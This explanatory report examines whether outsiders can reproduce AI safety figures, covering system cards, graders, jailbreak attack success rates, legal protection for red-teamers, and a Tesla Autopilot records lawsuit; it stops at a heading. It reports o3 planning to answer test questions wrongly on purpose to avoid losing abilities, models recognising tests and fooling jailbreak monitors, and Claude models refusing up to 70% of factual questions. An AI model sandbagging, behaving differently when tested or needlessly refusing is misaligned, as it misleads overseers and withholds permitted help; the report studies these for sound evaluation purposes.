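# Can outsiders reproduce the safety figures AI developers publish?

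## What an outsider needs to reproduce a safety figure

A safety figure is a number an AI developer publishes as evidence about the risk a model poses or the safeguards around it. Examples include the share of harmful requests the model refuses, its score on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the number of experts in a survey who found it useful for some harmful purpose. Developers cite these figures to explain why they think a model is fit for release. They also run most of the tests themselves and often keep the test questions private, so a reader who doubts a figure can rarely check it from the published document.

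Most safety figures appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Its figures include a harmless response rate of 94.67%, a score of 0.58 on a virology test where human experts average 0.221, and a count of seven participants out of nine who thought a biology exercise impossible without the model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports. A risk report is a periodic written argument about how much risk a developer's models pose, often with a fuller private version that only selected reviewers see. Companies repeat their figures in announcements too. In OpenAI's *path to astra*, the company reported that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak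 tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals.)

### Rerun, reanalysis and review

A rerun repeats the developer's test on the same model, with the same materials, to check whether the result is the same. It requires access to the model, the prompts, the settings and the grading rules. Reruns are good at finding mistakes in how a test was run. For example, nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the original runs. Readers could not have detected the error from the first version.

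A reanalysis recalculates the published number from the original raw data (the stored prompts, answers and grades). The analyst does not need the model, so this works even if the developer has withdrawn it. Reanalysis can expose arithmetic errors, discarded trials and doubtful grades, but it cannot fix flaws in how the developer collected the data.

In a review, an outsider checks the evidence and reasoning behind a figure without repeating the test. A good reviewer can spot a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, but will miss a fault in the test run that nobody recorded.

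The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, sorts third-party assessments by purpose. "Confirmation" includes replication testing, in which outsiders rerun a test. It also includes methodology review, which checks whether a test measures what the developer claims, and holistic review, which examines the reasoning from test results to the decision to release. "Robustness" covers outsiders' use of their own methods, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards. In "supplementation", outside experts add skills or capacity to the developer's own testing. Breaking a safeguard may reveal something more important than whether a refusal rate was right, but it does not reproduce the rate.

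To rerun an evaluation, assessors may need a near-identical model and complete documentation, from exact prompts to scoring rubrics. The Forum concedes that this is often hard to achieve, so assessors tend to rerun only results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. The Forum's scheme has no separate entry for reanalysis, even though reanalysis would not require developers to share the model.

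### What fixes a number

An outsider needs to know which version of a model the developer tested, because one commercial name can cover several. Developers save snapshots during training, and these can behave differently. Anthropic ran its harmful-request tests on the final snapshot of Fable 5.1, but took several biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot that had not been trained to refuse, because refusals had lowered the scores. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch.

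Safeguards can affect a safety figure more than the model snapshot does. The 94.67% harmless response rate is for Fable 5.1 reached through the API, the interface for programmers, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of a conversation). On the consumer site claude.ai, with its system prompt, Anthropic measured 99.53%. Both figures are correct for the same model, but the failure rates, 5.33% and 0.47%, differ elevenfold. Neither figure includes the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

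An outsider also needs the test items. OpenAI builds its main refusal benchmark from conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding well, so error rates on the benchmark do not estimate error rates in ordinary use. OpenAI also changes its policies, datasets and graders over time, so it advises against comparing scores across system cards.

An outsider also needs the elicitation details, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions with images, to support settings for how much a model thinks before it answers. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic regards the differences as too small to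 mean anything, which is probably right, but an outsider with the old version would get the opposite ranking from the new one.

The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success, a failure or a refusal. Anthropic deliberately grades answers to harmful requests strictly. In one of its examples, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. This answer counted as a failure under the strict rule, but a more lenient grader could have called it a refusal.

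The number of attempts matters because a determined user will try more than once. In its tests against attackers who adapt over several turns, OpenAI allows *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*.

Exclusions are easy to overlook. When Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, would not answer a question, it sometimes sent the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers in its scores. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

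Finally, an outsider needs the threshold that turns a score into "safe enough". Anthropic calls a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to a large machine-learning conference, separates the descriptive claim that a model scores X from the normative claim that it is safe enough. A rerun directly tests only the descriptive claim. The threshold is a judgement, and an outsider can only ask for the reasons behind it. Vishwarupe and colleagues write that reproducing a refusal rate requires the prompt set, the judging protocol, the model's version identifier and the scoring rubric. They find that developers typically withhold the prompts, omit the instructions to raters and give no rationale for the threshold.

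### An invented example: 94% of 200 prompts

Every number in this example is invented. A developer sends 200 harmful prompts to a model, once each. An automated grader marks 188 of the answers as refusals, and the developer publishes a refusal rate of 94%.

If the prompts are a random sample of the harmful requests that matter, the standard error (the typical distance between the sample's rate and the rate over all such requests) is

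√(0.94 × 0.06 / 200) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 90.7% to 97.3%. An outsider who repeats the test with 200 fresh prompts of the same kind should expect a result within about 4.7 points of the developer's, 19 times out of 20. With the same 200 prompts the gap should usually be smaller, because only the randomness in the model's answers remains. A rerun that gives 92% is therefore no evidence of a false report.

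The refusal rate also depends on the grader. The first grader looked for a sentence that declines the request. A stricter one that checks the whole answer would count 14 of the 188 refusals as failures because they go on to give usable detail, which lowers the rate from 94% to 87% (174 out of 200). The answers are the same, so a larger sample would not close the gap, and a rerun with the developer's own grader would again give about 94%. An analyst who had the stored answers would find the problem without running the model. Exclusions can raise the rate. If the developer discards six of the original twelve failures because the prompts were badly worded, the rate becomes 188 out of 194, or 96.9%.

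Suppose next that an attacker gets ten attempts at each prompt, under the original grader, and the model passes only if it refuses every time. If each attempt carries an independent 6% risk on every prompt, the chance of ten refusals is 0.94¹⁰, about 54%. But the risk may be uneven. If the model always fails on twelve prompts and never on the other 188, the rate stays at 94% after ten attempts. If it fails a fifth of the time on 60 prompts and never on the rest, the rate is also 94% on single attempts but about 73% over ten. The published figure is consistent with all three cases, so an outsider needs repeated runs, or the developer's records of them, to tell which applies. With the stricter grader and an even spread of risk, the ten-attempt rate would be 0.87¹⁰, about 25%.

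If this developer had promised to release only models that refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts, whether it could release the model would depend on which grader it used.

### Reproducible numbers that do not measure safety

If outsiders also get 94%, they have good reason to think that the developer ran the test as described and reported the result correctly, but they do not yet know that the model is safe. A model that refuses everything would score 100%, which is why Anthropic also reports how often Fable 5.1 refuses harmless requests (0% on the API, 0.34% on claude.ai).

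A harder problem arises when a test measures the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of questions about pathogens that might measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must design DNA fragments that assemble into dangerous viruses and get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic admits that the automatic scoring may reject workable designs and pass designs that would not produce a functional virus, errors that even a careful rerun would repeat. It intends to drop the test.

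A model's behaviour can also distort its test results. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research in which frontier models gave dishonest answers that fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor the researchers tried. They also cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour to match. Repeating a test does not fix such errors, because the model may recognise the second test as easily as the first. This limits the value of a rerun, but a rerun is still worth doing because there is little point in arguing over what a figure measures if it cannot be reproduced.

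### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point for a specific disclosure. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion, and the companies could then contest their scores.

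The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2024 average was 58, but the fall is difficult to interpret, since the team had meanwhile introduced 55 new indicators, kept only 9 unchanged and made several stricter. The individual indicators are more useful here. To count as externally reproducible, an evaluation needed public code and prompts:

| Kind of evaluation | Companies that disclosed results | Companies that made them reproducible |
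|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 of 13 | 2 (AI21 Labs, IBM) |
| Risks | 4 of 13 | 1 (IBM) |
| Effect of safeguards trained into the model | 3 of 13 | 0 |

No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the extent to which test questions appeared in the training data. Anthropic and OpenAI published results of all three kinds, but outsiders could reproduce none of them by this standard. The standard is demanding for tests about weapons, because publishing the prompts could do harm.

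McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, academia and civil society to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge. Its 28 criteria cover most of the components above: the number and type of items, the grader, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation, the number of runs and the results that would rule a danger in or out. A developer may keep a hazardous detail private if an independent party sees it and publicly vouches for it. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard concerns the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, and that even a very detailed report may not permit a rerun if the model or the test is private.

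Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because some criteria are alternatives to each other, the total is 23. Of these, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were only partly met, and 7 were not met by any. No single test was documented as completely as these combined totals suggest. The best-documented test in the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, the best in the o3 report 11 of 20, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19.

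| Item | What Reed and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Example question and answer | Missing from all three reports |
| Full account of elicitation | Missing from all three, though some gave basic details |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Missing from all three, though Anthropic gave thresholds for single tests |
| Confidence intervals on the virology test | Gemini 2.5 Pro only |
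| Human expert scores on the virology test | o3 and Claude 4 only |
| Changes to a test's usual method | Clear in the o3 report for a test on laboratory protocols; implications unexplained for the virology test |

The last item had consequences. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's makers later ran their harder version, in which a model must pick out every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in a dangerous skill. (The makers published the harder version as their recommended method only after that report came out.)

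Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, which they chose for being among the most detailed of their time. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. They have the impression that reporting has grown more detailed over the years.

A larger and more recent count is less reassuring. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results, most of them from general benchmarks rather than safety tests. They checked whether each result came with a bare minimum of settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the results. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, outsiders reported 16.6% of the settings on average and developers reported 0.0%.

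### Routes to the missing material

Anyone can test a released model as an ordinary customer, with public prompts or their own. Outsiders may be able to obtain data that a company has given to a government agency through a public-records request, sometimes only after a lawsuit. Securities law forbids companies from misleading their investors, so a regulator or court can demand the evidence behind a doubtful safety claim. Journals and research funders can make data sharing a condition of publication or a grant. Legislatures can require companies to open data or models to officials or approved researchers. A developer can also give an outsider access voluntarily, on terms it largely sets.

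## Rerunning tests with ordinary access to the model

Anyone with a paid account can put questions to a commercial model and grade the answers. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it privately. Either kind of access is enough to rerun a test if the test is public and the developer has described the settings it used. Many capability scores come from public tests, so these are the easiest self-reported numbers to check.

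### GPQA scores that an outsider could confirm

Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models, compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with its own scores. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
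| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

(Mistral had published no GPQA score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that Mistral endorsed.)

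The last column comes from a one-sample z-test, which divides the gap between the two scores by Epoch's standard error. For GPT-5 that is (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 ≈ 0.55. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 59% of the time. A z-value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would have counted as significant, and none of the eight was close to either threshold.

This is good evidence that these developers did not grossly inflate their scores. It is weaker evidence against small exaggerations, because the test would have flagged GPT-5's reported score only if it differed from Epoch's by more than 4.3 points, and Opus 4.1's only if it differed by more than 6.3. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average gap across the seven was 1.1 points. Pooling the seven z-values gives about 1.1, well within the range expected by chance.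 Epoch adds that its results may not hold for other benchmarks or for a developer's other models, and that the comparison would miss any bias in Epoch's own method.

GPQA also measures scientific knowledge, which makes it a poor guide to safety figures. Outsiders can get the questions, and each has one correct letter, so there is little room for dispute over grading. A developer gains from a high GPQA score, and a rival or a customer can expose an inflated one. But on a test of dangerous knowledge, the reassuring score is a low one, and a developer can get it by not trying very hard to draw out the model's best performance, a problem Epoch's comparison could not have detected.

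### The disputed o3 score on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing power used on each answer. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch produced, and every other available model scored below 2% on it. Customers could not check OpenAI's figure until it released o3 in April 2025. Epoch then tested the public model and got about 10%. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the 25% was probably an upper bound, from a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI later sold.

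Dataconomy lists several possible reasons for the gap. The test set-ups may have differed, and the public model was tuned for chat and product use and ran with less computing power than the December version. Epoch also pointed out that OpenAI's published results included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's 10%. Both numbers can therefore be correct, but OpenAI's research chief quoted the one for a version customers could not buy. If FrontierMath had measured a dangerous skill, a customer's rerun would have understated by more than half what OpenAI could get out of o3.

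Epoch AI was only partly an outsider. It confirmed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the test, and admitted that it had not been clear enough about the relationship. Crouse points out in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI also owns the content. To its credit, Epoch still published a score that embarrassed its funder. But most of the problems are private, so an outsider without such a relationship could not have repeated the test.

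### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API and compared the results with those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies had the access of an ordinary customer, except that each relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the other's tests.

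| What OpenAI tested | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | A password in the model's instructions, which a simulated user tries to extract | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 variations | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of the Claude models; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly weaker |
| Factual accuracy without web search | Short questions and biographical details | Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors |
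| Deception under pressure | 13 scenarios, each run 100 times | Lowest rates for o3 and Sonnet 4; almost no difference between the companies |

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the OpenAI models Anthropic tested appeared seriously misaligned. o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more often willing to help with misuse.

Some of Anthropic's results agreed with what OpenAI already believed. OpenAI's own tests had suggested that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were more robust, and Anthropic's tests of o3 supported that. The weakness of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 against jailbreaks was consistent with OpenAI's earlier system cards, and Anthropic's findings about misuse broadly matched problems that OpenAI was already working on. The results agreed on which models do better and where they fail,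 but neither company tried to reproduce a figure that the other had published, so the exercise did not confirm any particular number.

The comparison between companies is also shaky, as OpenAI acknowledges. For one test, human testers had found conversations that made particular models fail, and OpenAI replayed them to the other models. OpenAI developed its deception scenarios mostly against its own smaller reasoning models. Another company's model may have different weaknesses that these tests miss. In a test where the model plays a maths tutor who must not reveal the answer, OpenAI had to use only the system message and leave out the separate "developer message" that its own models accept, because Claude has no equivalent. With the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. A customer who wants to know how GPT-4.1 behaves in a real product might prefer the score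 with the developer message.

The automatic grader caused the most trouble. When OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the jailbreak failures, they concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and o3 and o4-mini. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often marked tactful redirections as failures, and the Claude models redirected more often. A reader with only the scores would have ranked the two companies' reasoning models on a gap that came mostly from grading errors.

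### Reruns on downloadable models

Downloadable weights make a rerun easier because the model stays the same between tests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, used this to recheck two academic studies of jailbreaks on Llama 2, a family of models whose weights Meta had released.

The first study, by Huang and colleagues, found that certain sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, collected 49 answers to each of the same 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings, or about 240,000 answers per model. On a single attempt, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting. The settings made a large difference only when one success in 49 attempts was enough to count. The rerun partly contradicted the original claim,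 which Huang and colleagues had meant to apply to single attempts.

The second study, by Chu and colleagues, compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. On the smaller Llama 2 chat model, the best method succeeded for 88% of the harmful questions, and most of the others for less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model each question 50 times without a jailbreak, at one highly random sampling setting, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the questions. They used a different grader, so the results are not strictly comparable, but many of the jailbreak methods seem to have been less effective than asking the plain question repeatedly.

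Neither rerun tested a developer's own safety figure, but they show that outsiders can overturn a published result about a model's safety if they have the weights and the prompts. Even then, the work was harder than it needed to be, because researchers often defined their success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the code they released. Chouldechova and colleagues would have preferred to reanalyse existing records for their case study, but the records were not detailed enough, so they had to run new experiments.

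In 2026 a small group that replicates AI safety research proposed making such reruns routine. Whenever a developer released a new frontier model, a student would run a chosen set of published safety experiments overnight, and a more experienced researcher would review the results before publication. Each paper would cost between nothing and about $5,000 to rerun. The group would publish even if it found nothing unexpected, and it planned to start with one part-time undergraduate. It had already replicated several papers that summer and had run into incomplete code and settings that differed from the published ones. It also found that writing up the results could take longer than the engineering.

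The proposal concerns research experiments that system cards usually omit, so it would add to developers' figures but not check them. Rerunning the tests behind a system card's safety table would check them more directly, but no outsider appears to have published such a rerun for a 2026 model. Running a few thousand prompts costs little, so the obstacle is probably that developers withhold the prompts.

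### When attack success rates are comparable

An outsider who lacks the developer's prompts can write new ones and compare the results with the published figure. Many of these comparisons use an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which an attack gets the model to comply. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these rates are often not comparable, and that a larger sample does not fix the problem.

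An attack's success rate depends partly on the number of attempts allowed. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival method. Their attack had 392 attempts at each prompt and succeeded if the best of the 392 answers was harmful, while the rival had one attempt. If a model gives a harmful answer only 1% of the time, the probability of at least one in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old drug by its three-year rate.

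The test items can also differ from what their label suggests. Chu and colleagues built a set of 160 questions meant to violate AI companies' policies. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, which most people would consider harmless. In the "political activities" category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten questions. They considered seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. The reported success rate of over 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category is therefore weak evidence that the models were unsafe.

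Grader errors are harder to spot. Suppose that a fraction α of a model's answers are really harmful. The grader correctly flags a share T of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share F of the safe ones. On average the measured rate will be

measured rate = T × α + F × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both produce harmful answers half the time, and a grader that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rate of harmful answers is nevertheless 0.46 for one model and 0.60 for the other. On the first model, the grader marks 76% of harmful answers and 16% of safe ones as harmful (T = 0.76, F = 0.16). On the second, it marks 90% and 30% (T = 0.90, F = 0.30). The whole difference in the measured rates comes from the kind of mistake the grader makes on each model. In practice, Andriushchenko and colleagues, whom the paper cites, noticed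 that Claude 2.1 had a way of answering safely that their graders often mistook for compliance, an error that was rare with other models. OpenAI had the same kind of difficulty with Claude's tactful refusals in 2025.

An outsider can correct for this by grading a sample of answers by hand to estimate T and F for each model. Rearranging the formula gives α = (measured rate − F) / (T − F), which is 0.5 for both models in the example. The correction is only as accurate as the hand grading, and it requires the models' answers, which developers rarely publish.

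The objection is strongest against rankings of different companies' models and comparisons between studies. It is weaker against a strict rerun, which keeps the attempts, items and grader the same, because any grader error will be the same both times. A customer who writes a new test can't rely on this. If the customer measures 85% refusals where the developer reported 94%, the developer can reply that the prompts were different, and will often be right.

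### Models that recognise tests

Even a perfectly matched test may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, and concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder.

The cross-tests of 2025 produced some small examples. In one scenario, OpenAI told o3 that it was being tested and led it to believe that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored high. In its reasoning, o3 planned to get some questions wrong on purpose. OpenAI stresses that such scenarios are artificial and the behaviour highly unusual. Its staff could read the model's reasoning, whereas customers see at most a summary. Someone with only the final answers might have recorded o3 as less capable than it was. In another test, Sonnet 4 suspected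 that its instructions were part of a trick and obeyed neither those instructions nor the simulated attacker.

Some older safety experiments are now difficult to repeat because they were published. Developers train new models on text from the internet, which includes papers about these experiments, so a later model's training data may include a description of the scenario it is placed in. An outsider can write new scenarios that look like ordinary requests and keep them private, but then nobody else can rerun the test.

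### What ordinary access cannot reach

Developers often don't sell access to the versions of a model that matter most for assessing dangerous capabilities. A customer who takes the biology questions from a test of a helpful-only model and puts them to the public model will mostly measure its refusals. Someone with downloadable weights can remove the refusals through further training, as OpenAI did when it assessed its open-weight gpt-oss models (see "Checking the evidence without repeating the test"). Outsiders can't do this with models available only through an account.

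Outsiders who pay for access to a model still cannot get the test items its developer withholds. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that developers who summarise what their outside attackers achieved almost never publish the protocol. When a developer claims that a safeguard resists 99% of jailbreaks, it usually keeps the jailbreaks secret.

A developer can update a commercial model or its safeguards after publishing the system card, so an outsider who gets a different result cannot tell whether the original figure was wrong or the model has changed. The developer can also eventually retire the model. Outsiders cannot test a model before its release either, as with o3 between December 2024 and April 2025, although safety figures matter most then because they help justify the release.

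Vishwarupe and colleagues regard Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as an example of the most cooperative current disclosure. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and the research centre CETaS published outside evaluations. But key parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and third parties still could not reproduce the safety claims.

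### Account bans and legal protection for testers

Testing refusals means sending a model hundreds of requests that its terms of use forbid, and the developer may respond by closing the account. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, complained that companies prohibited outsiders from testing whether jailbreaks could turn their models into a threat to national security. The companies meanwhile advertised their own tests, which nobody could validate.

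*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers voluntarily commit to a legal and a technical safe harbor. The legal one is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing what they find. The technical one would protect those researchers' accounts from termination. The paper insists that a company should not be the sole judge of who is acting in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic could be under their policies at the time. This matters because the company has an interest in the result.

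Researchers also sought an exemption from section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in October 2024 it rejected one for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes part of the decision, because the office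 also clarified that common techniques for this research do not violate section 1201. That removes one legal risk but doesn't help researchers whose accounts have been closed. The next round of exemptions is under way, and the first comments on ten proposed classes are due by December 7, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

Other federal protection is limited. The Justice Department has a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but the policy gives researchers no enforceable right, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review. The review also covers ten state bills on frontier AI, four of which have become law. None of the ten contains a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model, and the clauses that mention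 "good faith" do not cover independent testing.

Voluntary protection for researchers has expanded a little further. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, grants limited exemptions from its terms of use, and supports researchers if a third party brings a claim against them. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

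According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI selects and commissions the members of its testing network. Anthropic's disclosure policy protects people whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability and who do no more than necessary to prove it exists. Rerunning a refusal-rate test fits badly under such a policy because the researcher has to send many harmful requests, most of which the model will probably refuse, and report the refusals as well as the failures.

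## The public-records lawsuit over Tesla's 40 percent crash reduction

Some safety figures rest on data that no customer could collect. A car owner cannot find out how often airbags went off in thousands of other people's cars, but a regulator may have obtained the numbers from the manufacturer. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency refuses, although agencies can withhold some records under nine exemptions. A small statistics firm used the Act to get the data behind a federal claim about Tesla's cars and found that the data did not support the claim.

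### The claim and the lawsuit

In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Tesla Model S went under a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's package of driver-assistance features. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, investigated and reported in January 2017 that it had found no defect. It added that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had dropped by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. NHTSA counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed. The press took the finding as a vindication of Autopilot. According to Claims Journal, Tesla cited it in 2018 after another driver died in California with Autopilot engaged.

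NHTSA did not publish the number of crashes or miles, so nobody could check the percentage or calculate a margin of error. *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) describes how statistician Randy Whitfield tried to get both numbers through Quality Control Systems Corp., the data-analysis company he runs in Maryland. The company filed its request on February 24, 2017. NHTSA promised an answer by April 14 but sent nothing. The company sued on June 28 and learned only on July 21 that NHTSA had denied the request because disclosure was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm".

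In September 2018 the judge rejected NHTSA's argument. The government released the data on November 27, 2018, before a final judgment and 641 days after the request. Tesla did not publicly object.

Whitfield had consulted for plaintiffs' lawyers, as Wolfe reported in *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits* (2019), though he said that no client had funded the suit. His motives matter less because anyone can now download the spreadsheet and repeat his calculations.

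### The missing miles

The totals in NHTSA's spreadsheet reproduce its figure:

before Autosteer: 86 deployments / 64.8 million miles ≈ 1.33 per million miles

after Autosteer: 192 deployments / 235.9 million miles ≈ 0.81 per million miles

The second rate is about 39% lower than the first, so NHTSA had done the division correctly. If it had published these four totals in 2017, outsiders could have confirmed the percentage and would have had little reason to doubt it. The error was in how NHTSA had added up the miles of individual cars, and finding that error required the data for each car.

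An analyst needs a car's odometer reading at installation to divide its mileage into before and after. NHTSA asked Tesla for that reading, but Tesla apparently sent two others, the last one before installation and the next one after it. Quality Control Systems Corp. learned this only from a letter NHTSA wrote to Tesla after the ruling. When the two readings match, they give the mileage at installation, but they matched for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars.

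If a car had odometer readings of 5,000 miles before installation and 9,000 after, NHTSA counted the first 5,000 miles as "before" and everything beyond 9,000 as "after", leaving out the 4,000 in between. For another 14,260 cars, it had only the later reading and counted no "before" miles. It still counted all the airbag deployments, including any that occurred during the miles it left out.

| What the data contain | Cars | Deployments before | Million miles before | Deployments after | Million miles after |
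|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two different readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later reading | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading (NHTSA assumed Autosteer came with the car) | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| Other combinations | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |
| Total | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

(The negative mileage comes from eleven cars with no final reading. NHTSA treated the missing reading as zero and subtracted the earlier one from it.)

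Leaving out miles makes a crash rate too high, and it distorts the "before" rate more because that rate is based on fewer miles. In the 8,881 cars with two different readings, the gaps between readings add up to about 58 million miles, which is 2.6 times the "before" mileage that NHTSA counted for those cars. If those miles were split evenly between the two periods, the overall fall in the crash rate would shrink from 39% to about 21%. If they all belonged to the "before" period, the crash rate would have risen by about 16%. Neither calculation includes the unknown early mileage of the 14,260 cars with only a later reading. The full dataset therefore cannot show whether crashes became more or less frequent.

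### The cars with complete data

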